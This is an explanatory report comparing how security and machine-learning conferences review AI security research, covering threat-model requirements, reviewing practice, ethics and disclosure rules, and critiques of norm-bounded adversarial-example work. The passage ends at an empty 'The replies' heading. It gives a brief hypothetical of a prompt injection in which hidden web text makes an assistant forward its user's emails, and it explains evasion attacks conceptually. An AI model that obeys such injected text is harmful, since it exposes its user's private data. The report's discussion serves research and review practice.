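# Publishing between security and machine learning: reviewers, venues and incentives in AI security research

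## Who are the two research communities, and how do their conferences choose papers?

AI security is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems, including attacks on privacy, and of defences against them. A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can tamper with the training data, craft an input that the system will process incorrectly, or query the system until its answers reveal what was in the training data. Two research communities work on these problems. Security researchers have a background in networks, operating systems, malware and cryptography, while machine-learning researchers have a background in how models learn. Each community has its own conferences, and a paper on AI security usually has to convince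 the reviewers of one or the other.

AI security includes research on the *security of machine learning (ML)* but not *ML for security*, and newcomers easily confuse the two. Suppose a company trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to tell malicious phone apps from harmless ones. Building a better classifier is ML for security, because it applies machine learning to a security task. Rewriting a malicious app so that the classifier labels it harmless is research on the security of ML, because the model is the target. Conference organisers make the same distinction. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) and ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* tell authors who apply machine learning to a security task to file the paper under that task.

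### Some vocabulary

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues give the example of a system that watches a network for intruders. An insider may have access to the detection model, while an eavesdropper may have only recordings of the traffic. The insider is strictly the stronger attacker, so a claim that the system is "secure" means little until the researcher specifies the attacker. An attack is called white-box if it uses inside information about the model, and black-box if it works only by probing the model from outside.

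The "SoK" in that title stands for "systematization of knowledge". An SoK paper organises and assesses existing research, and some security conferences recognise it as a separate type of paper.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the training data came from the patients of one clinic, correctly inferring that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

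Many evasion attacks use the model's gradient, a calculation of how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Some defences hide the gradient without fixing the underlying weakness. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a defence look robust because the standard attack can no longer use the gradient. To check whether a defence is actually robust, a researcher needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

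### Two lineages

The older line of work began with spam. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli (2018), traces it to studies from 2004 and 2005 of how spammers could change a few well-chosen words to get past filters that learn from examples. Malware researchers took up the same problem. In both settings, the attacker was a familiar figure with something to gain, but had to keep the altered email readable or the altered program working.

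The other line of research dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks, the layered models behind then-recent advances in image recognition, would misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. The result was interesting even without a criminal to exploit it, because it was puzzling that models so good on ordinary pictures failed on nearly identical ones. Biggio and Roli connect the two lines and place the start of the field about a decade before the deep-learning results that made it famous.

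Papernot and colleagues surveyed both communities and found the work scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no shared vocabulary. Their survey, for example, uses an older term, "exploratory attacks", for everything an attacker does to a finished model without tampering with it, including crafting adversarial examples. A reader who knew the subject from deep-learning papers would be unlikely to search for it under that name.

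As a remedy, they proposed a common threat model covering the whole chain from sensor to action. For a self-driving car, that chain includes the camera, the software that prepares the image, the model that recognises a stop sign and the brakes. They said earlier work had looked at learning algorithms in isolation.

The diagnosis is eight years old and is the judgment of four specialists, who did not support it with citation data. The separation has also never been total. Nicolas Papernot, the survey's first author, sits on the program committee of a leading security conference, and the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook lists the survey as further reading on security.

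### Why conferences matter so much

In most sciences, researchers present work at a conference before publishing it in a journal. In computer science, the conference paper is usually the publication itself: full-length, peer-reviewed and part of a permanent record. The rules on double submission reflect this. For example, NDSS immediately rejects a paper that is also under review at a journal or another conference. Conferences also announce in advance when they will make their decisions, which suits a fast-moving field and researchers who are applying for jobs.

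Machine learning researchers still publish in journals. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) set up a track for 88 papers that three journals had already accepted, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, to give them "increased visibility" at the conference. This reflects one organiser's view of where the audience is and doesn't measure prestige, but it fits the field's general habit of publishing at conferences.

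The security venues in this report are the field's four leading conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), which began in Oakland in 1980; the USENIX Security Symposium; the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS); and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The ML venues are the three leading general machine learning conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

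### One paper at a security venue

Authors submitting a paper to the first of the two cycles of USENIX Security 2027 had to register its title, their names and its topics by August 18, 2026, and upload the paper by August 25. They also had to name every member of the program committee they had a conflict of interest with, such as a former supervisor or a recent co-author. The program committee is the group of researchers who review a conference's submissions and advise its chairs on which to accept.

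The chairs can desk-reject a paper, meaning they reject it without full review, for example because it is out of scope. Otherwise the paper goes to several committee members, who each write a review and give a score without knowing who wrote it. The authors never learn the reviewers' names. Matching papers to reviewers is inexact. ACM CCS uses titles and abstracts to do this, so authors may not change either after registration, and it divides the conference into tracks with their own committees. It still warns authors that anyone on the program committee may have to review any paper, and advises them to write the introduction for a general security researcher.

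Papers that do badly in the first reviews are rejected early, on October 6 in this cycle. Authors whose papers remain answer the reviews in a rebuttal between November 5 and 12, before the decision. Conferences differ in how much discussion they allow at this stage. NDSS planned a three-day rebuttal for its summer cycle, during a week-long discussion between authors and reviewers. For its 2026 symposium, IEEE let authors and reviewers exchange anonymous messages, and authors could present new results if these cleared up an open question. IEEE has tightened the rules for 2027. The committee decides which papers get an interactive rebuttal, and authors who add material that no reviewer asked for face immediate rejection.

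The reviewers then discuss the paper among themselves. Scores guide the discussion but don't determine the outcome. USENIX sends out decisions on December 3, a hundred days after the deadline.

Conferences differ in how they handle promising but flawed papers. USENIX can accept one on condition that a shepherd, a committee member who supervises the final changes, approves the result. These changes must be modest, such as clarifications or a franker discussion of limitations. ACM CCS allows a "minor revision", which can include small experiments, after which the reviewers decide again. NDSS allows the most extensive changes. Its reviewers can list revision tasks, which may include new implementations or proofs, and the authors have three or four weeks to complete them. If they do, the paper is accepted.

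IEEE S&P has abolished conditional acceptance. The committee judges the paper as submitted, apart from anything the reviewers requested during the rebuttal. It prints a short "meta-review" with each accepted paper, giving its reasons for accepting the paper and its remaining concerns. Authors can reply in print, or fix a problem and have a shepherd remove it from the meta-review.

Security venues have also begun to consider a paper's artifacts (code, data, models) during review. USENIX requires every submission to include an appendix explaining where reviewers can find the artifacts or why they are missing. If the artifacts can be made public, acceptance depends on their release. ACM CCS warns that reviewers may reject a paper if checking its central claim requires an artifact that the authors neither supply nor give a convincing reason for omitting.

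### One paper at an ML venue

ICLR offers the clearest contrast because most of its process is public. Its 2027 call for papers set a single paper deadline of September 25, 2026, though its author guidelines still give slightly earlier dates throughout. Reviewers look through the abstracts and bid for the papers they want to review. On November 5, ICLR posts the reviews on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read them. The authors are still anonymous at that point, and the reviewers remain anonymous afterward.

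Over the next two weeks of discussion, authors can reply at length and replace the paper with a revised version. ICLR raises the main-text limit from nine pages to ten for the revision, to make room for new results, and compares the two files so that reviewers can see what changed. Reviewers may disregard a revision that departs too far from the original. Outsiders can join the discussion if they sign their comments publicly. The reviewers then confer in private with the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, and authors receive the decision on December 16.

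Whatever the outcome, ICLR keeps the paper online with its reviews and adds the authors' names. The organisers argued on the ICLR blog that this is fair to reviewers, because people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it publicly. The policy makes a failed submission more damaging for authors, since the next set of reviewers can find the rejection, whereas rejections from security venues are private.

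NeurIPS keeps the process confidential during review. Authors choose a contribution type when they submit, such as theory, negative results or "use-inspired" work, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to take that type into account when they judge the paper. It expects most papers to fall under "general". According to NeurIPS's *Important Dates and Deadlines*, authors received their reviews for the 2026 conference on July 22 and could discuss them from July 27. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gives September 24 as the date for notifying authors of decisions, about twenty weeks after the May 6 deadline.

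### The rules side by side

The current rules of six of the seven conferences, all but ICML, compare as follows.

| Conference | Paper deadlines | Main text | Changes after review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Two: August, January | 13 pages | Modest changes under a shepherd; no major revision | Private |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Two: January, April | 12 pages | Minor revision, then a second decision | Private |
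| IEEE S&P 2027 | Two in the 2026 edition: June, November | 13 pages, plus 5 for references and appendices | No conditional acceptance; authors may address listed concerns | Private, with a public meta-review of accepted papers |
| NDSS 2027 | Two: May, August | 13 pages | Minor or major revision | Private |
| NeurIPS 2026 | One: May | 9 pages, 10 if accepted | Discussion with reviewers; an extra page in the final version | Confidential during review |
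| ICLR 2027 | One: September | 9 pages, 10 from the discussion onward | Authors may replace the paper during the discussion | Public, for rejected papers too |

The four security conferences each have two submission deadlines a year. USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS do not let authors resubmit a paper rejected in the first cycle to the second. IEEE S&P makes authors wait a full year from the original submission, and counts a complete rewrite of the same idea as the same paper. Authors therefore benefit from the eight deadlines mainly by submitting a rejected paper to a different conference, which they can do as long as it is not under review elsewhere.

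The three security venues with current timetables take between 77 and 100 days from deadline to first decision, while ICLR takes 82 and NeurIPS 141. By these timetables, security reviewing is not slow, although a major revision at NDSS adds about five or six weeks.

Security papers have far more room than ML papers to describe an attacker and a setting in the main text. The difference is larger than the page limits suggest, because security venues print in two dense columns and the two ML venues print in one. At an ML venue, much of that description has to go in an appendix, which reviewers need not read.

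USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS accept SoK papers, but ACM CCS does not. Neither ML venue has an equivalent category, although NeurIPS has separate tracks for position papers and for evaluations and datasets.

All of these conferences are struggling to handle the number of papers. IEEE S&P and NDSS allow an author at most six submissions per cycle, and USENIX Security and ACM CCS allow seven. ICLR's cap is twenty, which suggests how large machine-learning research is. IEEE S&P has cut its talks to a few minutes because the number of accepted papers keeps growing. ICLR reports that much of the recent rise in submissions across ML venues comes from papers with no author qualified to review.

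ICLR requires authors to review in return for submitting: each paper must normally have at least one qualified author who takes on three or more reviews. To qualify, an author must have published at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers machine learning, language processing, computer vision, general AI and robotics, and includes several journals but no security conferences. A researcher with ten papers at USENIX Security and none at a listed venue therefore counts as a newcomer, who owes no reviews and may submit only one paper without a qualified co-author. The list governs only the reviewing that authors owe, and ICLR invites suggestions for additions. As it stands, though, ICLR's compulsory reviewers are people who have published in machine learning and neighbouring fields, and many of the reviewers of AI security papers will come from this group.

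## What do security reviewers ask of a paper on machine learning?

All four security venues publish research on AI security, and two of them, ACM CCS and USENIX Security, give authors separate instructions for it. Both expect a threat model that covers more than usual. Authors have to describe the attacker and address whether the attack works beyond a single model and whether it could happen in practice. IEEE S&P and NDSS rely on general rules about scope.

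### The written rules

Suppose researchers discover that hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's emails. This is prompt injection, an attack that smuggles instructions into material the model reads. To submit the work to the track on the security and privacy of machine learning at ACM CCS, the researchers would need a threat model that covers four things:

- the attacker, here someone who can edit a web page but has no access to the assistant itself;
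- the threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system that an attack can go through, such as the model, the tool that fetches web pages and the email account;
- the generality of the attack, for example whether it also works on assistants built on unrelated models;
- the practicality of the attack, such as whether people's assistants would ever visit the page.

Authors can write an ordinary threat model before they run any experiments because it states assumptions, but generality and practicality are findings that need evidence. These two criteria can also conflict, since a flaw in one popular assistant could endanger millions of people and still reveal nothing about other models. CCS does not tell reviewers how to weigh them.

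CCS also asks that experiments match the threat model. If the attacker in the paper can only query a model, an experiment that uses the model's gradient does not support a claim about that attacker. CCS rules out threat models with "unrealistic assumptions or unlikely scenarios".

Authors who believe their paper needs no threat model can argue for an exemption in their track justification, a statement of about 200 words that every CCS author submits with the abstract. The statement must explain why the chosen track is the best match. The chairs desk-reject papers whose justification is empty or "dubious".

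CCS excludes several kinds of machine-learning paper, including those that collect examples or report trial-and-error probing, such as a list of prompts that made a chatbot misbehave. It also excludes purely theoretical work without actionable security insight and studies of general properties such as robustness to natural noise. It prefers contributions that apply to other cases: ways of assessing risk, attack patterns that work across models, systematic descriptions of a problem, and defences with a clear justification.

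USENIX Security lists the same four elements of a threat model, almost word for word, but says that papers "should" provide one where CCS says "must". It puts more weight on the audience, describing itself as a systems security venue and expecting machine-learning papers to matter to that wider community. It desk-rejects those it considers out of scope.

A paper on robustness needs an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. Research on helping a car recognise stop signs that a vandal has altered to fool it would qualify, but research on helping the car recognise stop signs in fog would not, even if both used the same training method.

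USENIX gives examples of how to choose a paper's primary field. A paper that uses language models to detect phishing sites belongs under web security, and PentestGPT, which uses them to probe computer systems for weaknesses, belongs under systems security. A benchmark of prompt injection attacks and defences belongs under security of ML.

USENIX puts an attack on a machine-learning pipeline for detecting phishing sites under web security, even though the model is the target, which complicates the usual distinction between ML for security and the security of ML. CCS leans the same way and requires authors who choose its machine-learning track to explain why they did not choose a track such as web or software security. An author who attacks a phishing detector may therefore get reviewers who know more about phishing than about adversarial examples.

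IEEE S&P may reject a paper on any topic, including machine learning, without full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy. It also expects theorists to make a convincing case that their results matter in practice. The topic list in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* has four entries on machine learning, all concerning its security: new attacks, the privacy of data, the integrity and availability of systems, and the verification of security properties.

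NDSS has a sub-committee on "Topic Concerns" that screens papers of doubtful fit and can desk-reject them. Its listed concerns include papers whose contribution is primarily in another field, such as AI or ML. NDSS also invites papers on the security of systems based on machine learning, including large language models, so authors have to persuade the sub-committee that their advance is in security rather than machine learning. NDSS used the same wording for its 2026 symposium. ACM ASIACCS, an Asian conference outside the leading four, goes further for 2027 and discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning.

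None of these organisers says in its call how many machine-learning papers it turns away on grounds of scope.

### How reviewers say they judge

Papers that pass these checks go to individual reviewers, whose standards are harder to define. Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 program committee members between November 2019 and March 2020 for *Flawed, but like democracy we don’t have a better system* (2022). They invited 70 people at random from the 313 who had served at least twice on the committees of the leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019. Twelve of the 21 interviewees had chaired a committee. Only two listed machine learning or AI security among their research interests, so the study is mainly evidence of how security reviewers judge papers in general.

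Nineteen of the 21 reviewers mentioned novelty when asked what criteria they used. Nine mentioned correctness, seven a complete evaluation and six good writing. None of the other 12 criteria came up more than four times. Practicality, which CCS now requires of every attack on machine learning, came up three times.

The figure for novelty includes reviewers who asked whether a paper improved on earlier work or addressed an interesting problem. It also includes those who looked for a new method or attack, a new insight, or something exciting. One committee chair called novelty "definitely subjective", because different reviewers value different things in the same paper. An author who applies a familiar attack in a new setting can't know in advance whether reviewers will consider that new.

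The interviewers asked an open question, and some of the twelve reviewers who didn't mention correctness may have taken it for granted. The low figure doesn't show that they would accept a paper they knew to be wrong.

Nobody listed the threat model as a criterion. It appeared only when the interviewers asked about "red flags" that could get a paper rejected, where one of the answers was failing to mention the attack model. Reviewers gave 52 such red flags in all. Many of them apply directly to machine-learning papers:

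- the authors test under favourable conditions, or on the wrong dataset or benchmark;
- they do not compare their method with competing solutions;
- they claim more than their results support;
- they have no convincing security argument or no clear security application.

Soneji and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have a clearer idea of what to reject than of what to accept. Their lists of 16 criteria and 52 red flags are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers divided the red flags more finely. Eight red flags concern writing and presentation, from bad grammar to incomprehensible graphs, while the criteria include a single entry for whether a paper is well written.

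One reviewer said that low acceptance rates can lead reviewers to search for reasons to reject a paper, and that a missing citation or experiment is an easy reason to find. A former chair said reviewers should resist this instinct. These are two people's impressions, but they are consistent with a process that has to reject most papers.

Interviewees' answers about papers outside their own area may be the most relevant to AI security. Four said they did their best and wrote a high-level review, since they couldn't properly learn the state of the art in the time available. But two others, both former chairs, said such a paper had almost certainly reached them because someone had to review it, so it probably didn't fit the conference. Reviewers often reject such papers and suggest another venue.

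One of these two chairs defended the practice, arguing that if nobody on the committee can review a paper meaningfully, the conference is probably the wrong audience for it. This is reasonable for a paper on network speed submitted to a security conference, but less so for a new branch of security, because a committee with few machine-learning specialists would keep rejecting the papers that might have given it a reason to recruit more. The interviews do not show how often this happened to AI security papers. CCS now has a separate committee for them, one of the remedies organisers have tried.

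Seven of the 21 reviewers interviewed said they turned to outside experts when they had low confidence in their own judgment, and 18 had at some point delegated reviewing, often to doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Delegation can bring in someone who knows machine learning well, but it can also leave the paper without an informed advocate when the committee discusses it. Several interviewees said that committee members who had not read a paper themselves added little to the discussion.

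Even a single reviewer may apply different standards to different papers. Five interviewees said they changed their criteria with the type of paper, and one of them found it hard to use the same rubric across such a broad field. Six complained that decisions on borderline papers seemed random, though the study did not test this by giving the same papers to different committees.

### What has changed since the interviews

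The interviews ended more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and the conferences have since grown much larger. Soneji and colleagues cite a total of 3,039 submissions to the four security venues in 2020. USENIX Security alone received 2,385 in 2025, according to its program chairs. These totals cover every topic, so they do not measure how much of the growth comes from AI.

Doupé (2025), a co-author of the interview study, presented its findings again in a workshop keynote, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, and described how the conferences had changed their procedures. The USENIX chairs had rejected 350 of those 2,385 papers, or 14.7%, for breaking submission rules. IEEE S&P had cut the number of possible decisions from five to three by 2022 and introduced public meta-reviews for 2024.

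Some of these changes affect how far the interviews still apply. Several interviewees liked being able to ask for revisions, because it let them tell authors what was missing and gave them a reason to look for improvements. IEEE S&P has since dropped that option, so a paper submitted without a convincing threat model has less chance to add one during review. NDSS has kept it, and also asks reviewers to separate their opinions from demonstrable technical weaknesses and to cite earlier work when they dispute a paper's novelty, which gives authors something specific to answer.

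In the blog post *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a committee member describes two rounds of reviewing. The conference accepted two of the 20 papers they reviewed. The post gives an overall acceptance rate of 12.7%, or 253 of 1,995 submissions. A "striking majority" of these 20 papers used AI, especially large language models, to look for unknown vulnerabilities. Many found real ones, but the conference rejected most of those papers.

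The reviewer explained that a vulnerability is a result but not yet a scientific contribution. The rejected papers typically described a target, an attack and what the attack uncovered. They had no precise research question, no explanation for the choice of targets and no evidence that the findings would hold elsewhere. Many treated the threat model as a formality. One of the two accepted papers had some of the same weaknesses, but the committee considered the vulnerabilities it reported serious enough to justify acceptance.

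The reviewer also advised authors to avoid words such as "novel" and "first ever", because they invite scepticism. Nearly everyone in the interviews looked for novelty, but reviewers don't necessarily believe authors who claim it.

The post is one reviewer's interpretation of a small batch of confidential papers, and outsiders cannot check it against the reviews. Most of the papers applied machine learning to security problems, so the post is only indirect evidence about AI security. Still, the reviewer's main complaint closely resembles the CCS rule against collections of examples and trial-and-error probes. In both cases, authors who have broken something need to explain what others can learn from it.

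### Ethics and disclosure

A paper that explains an attack can help criminals as well as defenders. Security researchers therefore usually disclose a vulnerability to the people responsible for the affected system before publication, so that they can fix it. Reviewers may ask whether the authors did this, and whether the research itself put anyone at risk.

A dispute over the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, drew attention to these questions. Researchers submitted flawed changes to test whether they could slip vulnerabilities into the kernel, and did so without the consent of the developers who handled the changes. IEEE S&P accepted the paper, but the researchers later withdrew it. During peer review, they had consulted their university's review board, which oversees research on people, and it had decided that the work was not human-subjects research.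 The episode helped prompt security conferences to set up their own ethics committees.

The four venues now have different rules, as their current calls show.

| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Disclosure of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ACM CCS 2026 | Appendix required if the work raises potential concerns | Listed as an example of how to reduce harm |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Appendix strongly encouraged | No separate requirement in the call |
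| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required field on the submission form, and a section in the final paper | Required by the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional section | Authors should report or discuss a plan for high-impact vulnerabilities |

IEEE S&P has the firmest rule on disclosure, since reviewers can treat a failure to disclose as grounds for rejection. USENIX Security has relaxed its requirement for ethics statements, which were mandatory in its previous edition. It expects established research methods to need little ethical analysis in most cases, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the committee can reject a paper on those grounds.

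Some attacks on machine learning are harder to disclose. If researchers trick a company's chatbot, they know whom to tell. But an attack that works across many models, which is what CCS means by generality, may affect dozens of developers, and an attack on a model that the researchers trained themselves may affect nobody yet. CCS addresses a related problem in its rules on sharing code and data, which let authors withhold material if releasing an attack method too early would endanger deployed systems. Authors have to justify doing so.

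In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) looked for discussions of ethics in all 1,154 papers that the four security venues published in 2024, when none of the venues required one. They found none in 839 papers, or 73%. Most of these papers presented theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or research on people.

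Of 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about one in five. Technical papers that raised ethics mostly discussed disclosure, which 257 papers in the full set mentioned. The researchers did not report how many papers had found a vulnerability that needed disclosing, so we cannot calculate a compliance rate. They also did not report figures for AI security, and a survey of published papers cannot show how many submissions were rejected on ethical grounds.

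To learn how reviewers reach these judgments, Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security and privacy researchers, many of whom had served on program or ethics committees. The interviewees probably cared about ethics more than most, since they had agreed to talk about it, but they had no common standard and often relied on instinct and experience. Several said they expected a written explanation, and one reported rejecting papers that did not explain the ethical details well enough.

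Reviewers mostly depend on what authors tell them. One interviewee said that a reviewer cannot determine whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors addressed the ethical issues in their write-up. Another described having to trust what cryptographers said about the benefits of their work, which the interviewee could not always assess. A security reviewer with little background in machine learning would have much the same difficulty assessing claims that an attack is too weak to misuse, or that publishing it will help defenders more than attackers.

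## What do machine-learning reviewers ask of a paper on security?

ML venues ask much the same of a security paper as of any other. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR gave their 2026 reviewers general criteria, and none told them to check for a threat model. Individual reviewers may still demand one.

### The review forms

NeurIPS reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. ICML uses the same scales, with soundness and presentation in place of quality and clarity. ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and what the work adds to the community's knowledge. ICLR's reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*,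 a third-party tally.

A reviewer who knows security can consider an attacker under each of these headings. The right-hand column below is an interpretation and does not come from the conferences.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider | Where a threat model could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or soundness | Whether evidence supports the claims and the assumptions are reasonable | A test against a weak attacker does not support a claim about a strong one |
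| Clarity or presentation | Whether an expert could reproduce the results | Nobody can repeat an attack without knowing what access the attacker had |
| Significance | Whether others will use the work or build on it | An attack that nobody would attempt may have little practical use |
| Originality | Whether the work offers new insights, methods, tasks or combinations | A new kind of attacker can be a new problem |

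NeurIPS and ICML tie their higher overall scores to a paper's impact on AI. Suppose researchers find that one bank's chatbot reveals account details when a customer phrases a request in a certain way. The bank would want to know, but an ML reviewer would probably ask what the flaw shows about language models in general. ACM CCS has a similar criterion, generality, but also considers whether the attack is practical.

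The ML venues' guidance does mention security by name, but as an ethical matter. NeurIPS lets reviewers flag a paper for "safety and security" concerns, and expects authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Ethics reviewers then comment on the flagged paper but can't reject it, though the program chairs can in extreme cases. ICML's ethics questions include a category for privacy and security. In both cases, reviewers are looking for harm the research might do, not checking whether the authors tested a defence against a competent attacker.

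The closest thing to a test of realism is in NeurIPS's rules for "use-inspired" papers, one of its contribution types. Such a paper has to show that its use case comes from the existing needs of people outside the NeurIPS community, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reject use cases built artificially around an interesting method. Reviewers should expect unusual datasets and comparisons with whatever people already use, including methods without machine learning. A defence for a working spam filter would fit this description well, but its authors would still have to write for an ML audience and offer insights that help others develop methods.

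For theory papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh a theorem's assumptions against its novelty and the norms of the existing literature. If earlier theorists have all assumed the same unlikely attacker, a new paper can do the same without much explanation. But CCS rules out unrealistic assumptions, however common they are.

An author who breaks a well-known defence might choose the "negative results" type. The paper would have to contradict a popular belief and offer deeper analysis than a report of a failed experiment, but it would not need to propose a fix.

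NeurIPS and ICML both ask reviewers for a confidence score, and the lowest score covers submissions outside the reviewer's area. NeurIPS also asks reviewers who feel unqualified to tell the area chair immediately. It forbids them to pass the paper to a colleague, a common practice among the security reviewers Soneji and colleagues interviewed. An outside expert can join the review only by formal invitation.

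### How authors meet these criteria

An ML paper on a defence usually introduces a new method and compares it with earlier ones on benchmarks, which are standard datasets with an agreed way of scoring. The authors repeat the comparison on several models and datasets, remove parts of the method to see which matter, and sometimes prove a theorem about why it works.

None of this is compulsory. ICLR tells reviewers that a paper need not beat the best existing results, and ICML counts new insight from evaluating existing methods as original. NeurIPS does not require experiments in theory papers.

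Still, the two sample reviews in ICLR's guide, which the organisers present as examples of good reviewing, help explain why authors include so much. Both come from earlier conferences and concern reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, so they illustrate the general habits of ML reviewers but aren't evidence of how they review security papers.

The first reviewer leans towards acceptance and asks which theorems are new. The reviewer also asks for results in more test environments, a study of how one setting affects performance, and a comparison of running times with two rival methods.

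The second reviewer leans towards rejection. In this reviewer's view, the paper doesn't show that the problem it addresses is real, gives no proof or other convincing evidence that its method is sound, and reports differences too small to be statistically significant. It may also compare its method with a badly tuned rival.

A reviewer with these habits would improve many security papers. The complaint about an undemonstrated problem is close to what a security reviewer means by a missing threat model. But a defence could pass all the other checks and still fail as soon as someone designed an adaptive attack against it. Testing on more datasets doesn't help if every test uses the same weak attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defences soon turned out not to work, and blamed this largely on the difficulty of evaluating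 security. They addressed their advice to reviewers as well as to people building defences.

Rules about recent work can also matter more in security than elsewhere. For its 2026 conference, ICLR did not require authors to compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline, or with papers available only as preprints, which are posted online without peer review. NeurIPS set a cut-off of March 1, about two months before its own deadline, although it still expects comparisons where feasible. Such rules are fair to someone who has just finished a new training method, but they may also give authors an excuse to test a defence without the newest attack, which a real attacker could use the day it appeared.

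### Why small changes to images suited ML venues

For years, much of the ML research on evasion attacks used one simple attacker, who takes an ordinary image and changes it by no more than a fixed amount. The mathematics is short. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let *F*(*x*) be the label that the model gives it. The model is robust at *x* if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

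The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the attacker's budget. Researchers write the norm as ℓp, where *p* determines how it combines the changes to individual pixels. The ℓ1 norm is the total of these changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, an attacker can alter every pixel, but each by at most about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

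To test a defence, researchers use the model's gradient to look for the change to each test image, within the budget, that most increases the model's error. They then report robust accuracy, the share of images the model still labels correctly.

This gave authors something definite to claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommended specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Another team can try to refute such a claim, and a reviewer can compare it with the figure for an earlier defence.

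The small budget also lets a computer score thousands of altered images without human help. Scoring requires the right label for each image, and if nobody can see the alteration, that label is the same as the original image's. If attackers could redraw a picture completely, someone would have to look at each result and decide what it showed.

The definition also lends itself to theorems. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a given image. Checking this exactly is NP-complete for deep networks, and in practice takes too long on large ones. Researchers therefore use approximate methods that sometimes fail to certify a safe image, or that give a guarantee with some probability of error. The probabilistic methods are also slow, so researchers typically test them on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection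 of labelled photographs (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*).

ML reviewers look for new methods, comparable scores and proofs. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found what they called the "standard rules" in well over fifty recent papers on defences. No source here shows that reviewing caused this approach to spread, and its convenience for researchers may be enough to explain it.

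These rules are a kind of threat model because they specify what the attacker knows and can do, but they leave out who the attacker is and what the attacker wants.

### The missing attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they could use, from those who must make an invisible change to a given image to those who can submit anything, and looked for real examples of each. They found examples of most types. Spammers can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything that might unlock it. The researchers found no convincing case, in any real product or service, of an attacker whose changes must be invisible.

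They then went through the examples that defence papers used as motivation. The most common was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. A vandal has no reason to keep the alteration invisible, and could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so a car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway.

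The other examples had similar problems. A driver trying to evade a traffic camera could use a spray that makes the number plate unreadable. Someone trying to pass a face scanner with a guard beside it would want a disguise that fooled both the scanner and the guard. A malware author would change whatever was useful in a program, without trying to keep the changes small.

Gilmer and colleagues also proposed a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier by making models less accurate on ordinary images. If an undefended model misreads 2 images in 100 and a defended one misreads 10, the attacker needs an average of 50 attempts against the undefended model and 10 against the defended one.

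They supported their argument with an experiment on the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break it within its ℓ∞ budget. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and altered only the background, leaving each digit readable, the defence failed on every image. In a second attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no information about the model and caused an error within six attempts half the time.

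MNIST is a very simple dataset, and the experiment doesn't refute the designers' result, since they had never claimed that their defence would stop such attacks. But it shows that a high score for one kind of change can be very weak evidence of how well a defence handles another.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore saw two possible ways forward. Researchers who wanted to improve security should start from a realistic attacker, ideally one already attacking a real system. Everyone else could drop the security motivation and present the work as a contribution to machine learning. If an imperceptible change to an input changes a model's prediction, the model has made a mistake, and the cause is worth finding whether or not an attacker would exploit it.

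That second option would have returned the subject to its origins. Measuring errors within a norm was first proposed as a toy problem that was easy to score and might lead to solutions for harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged that by 2018 the best solutions worked by optimising the score directly and did not seem to carry over to other attackers.

### The replies

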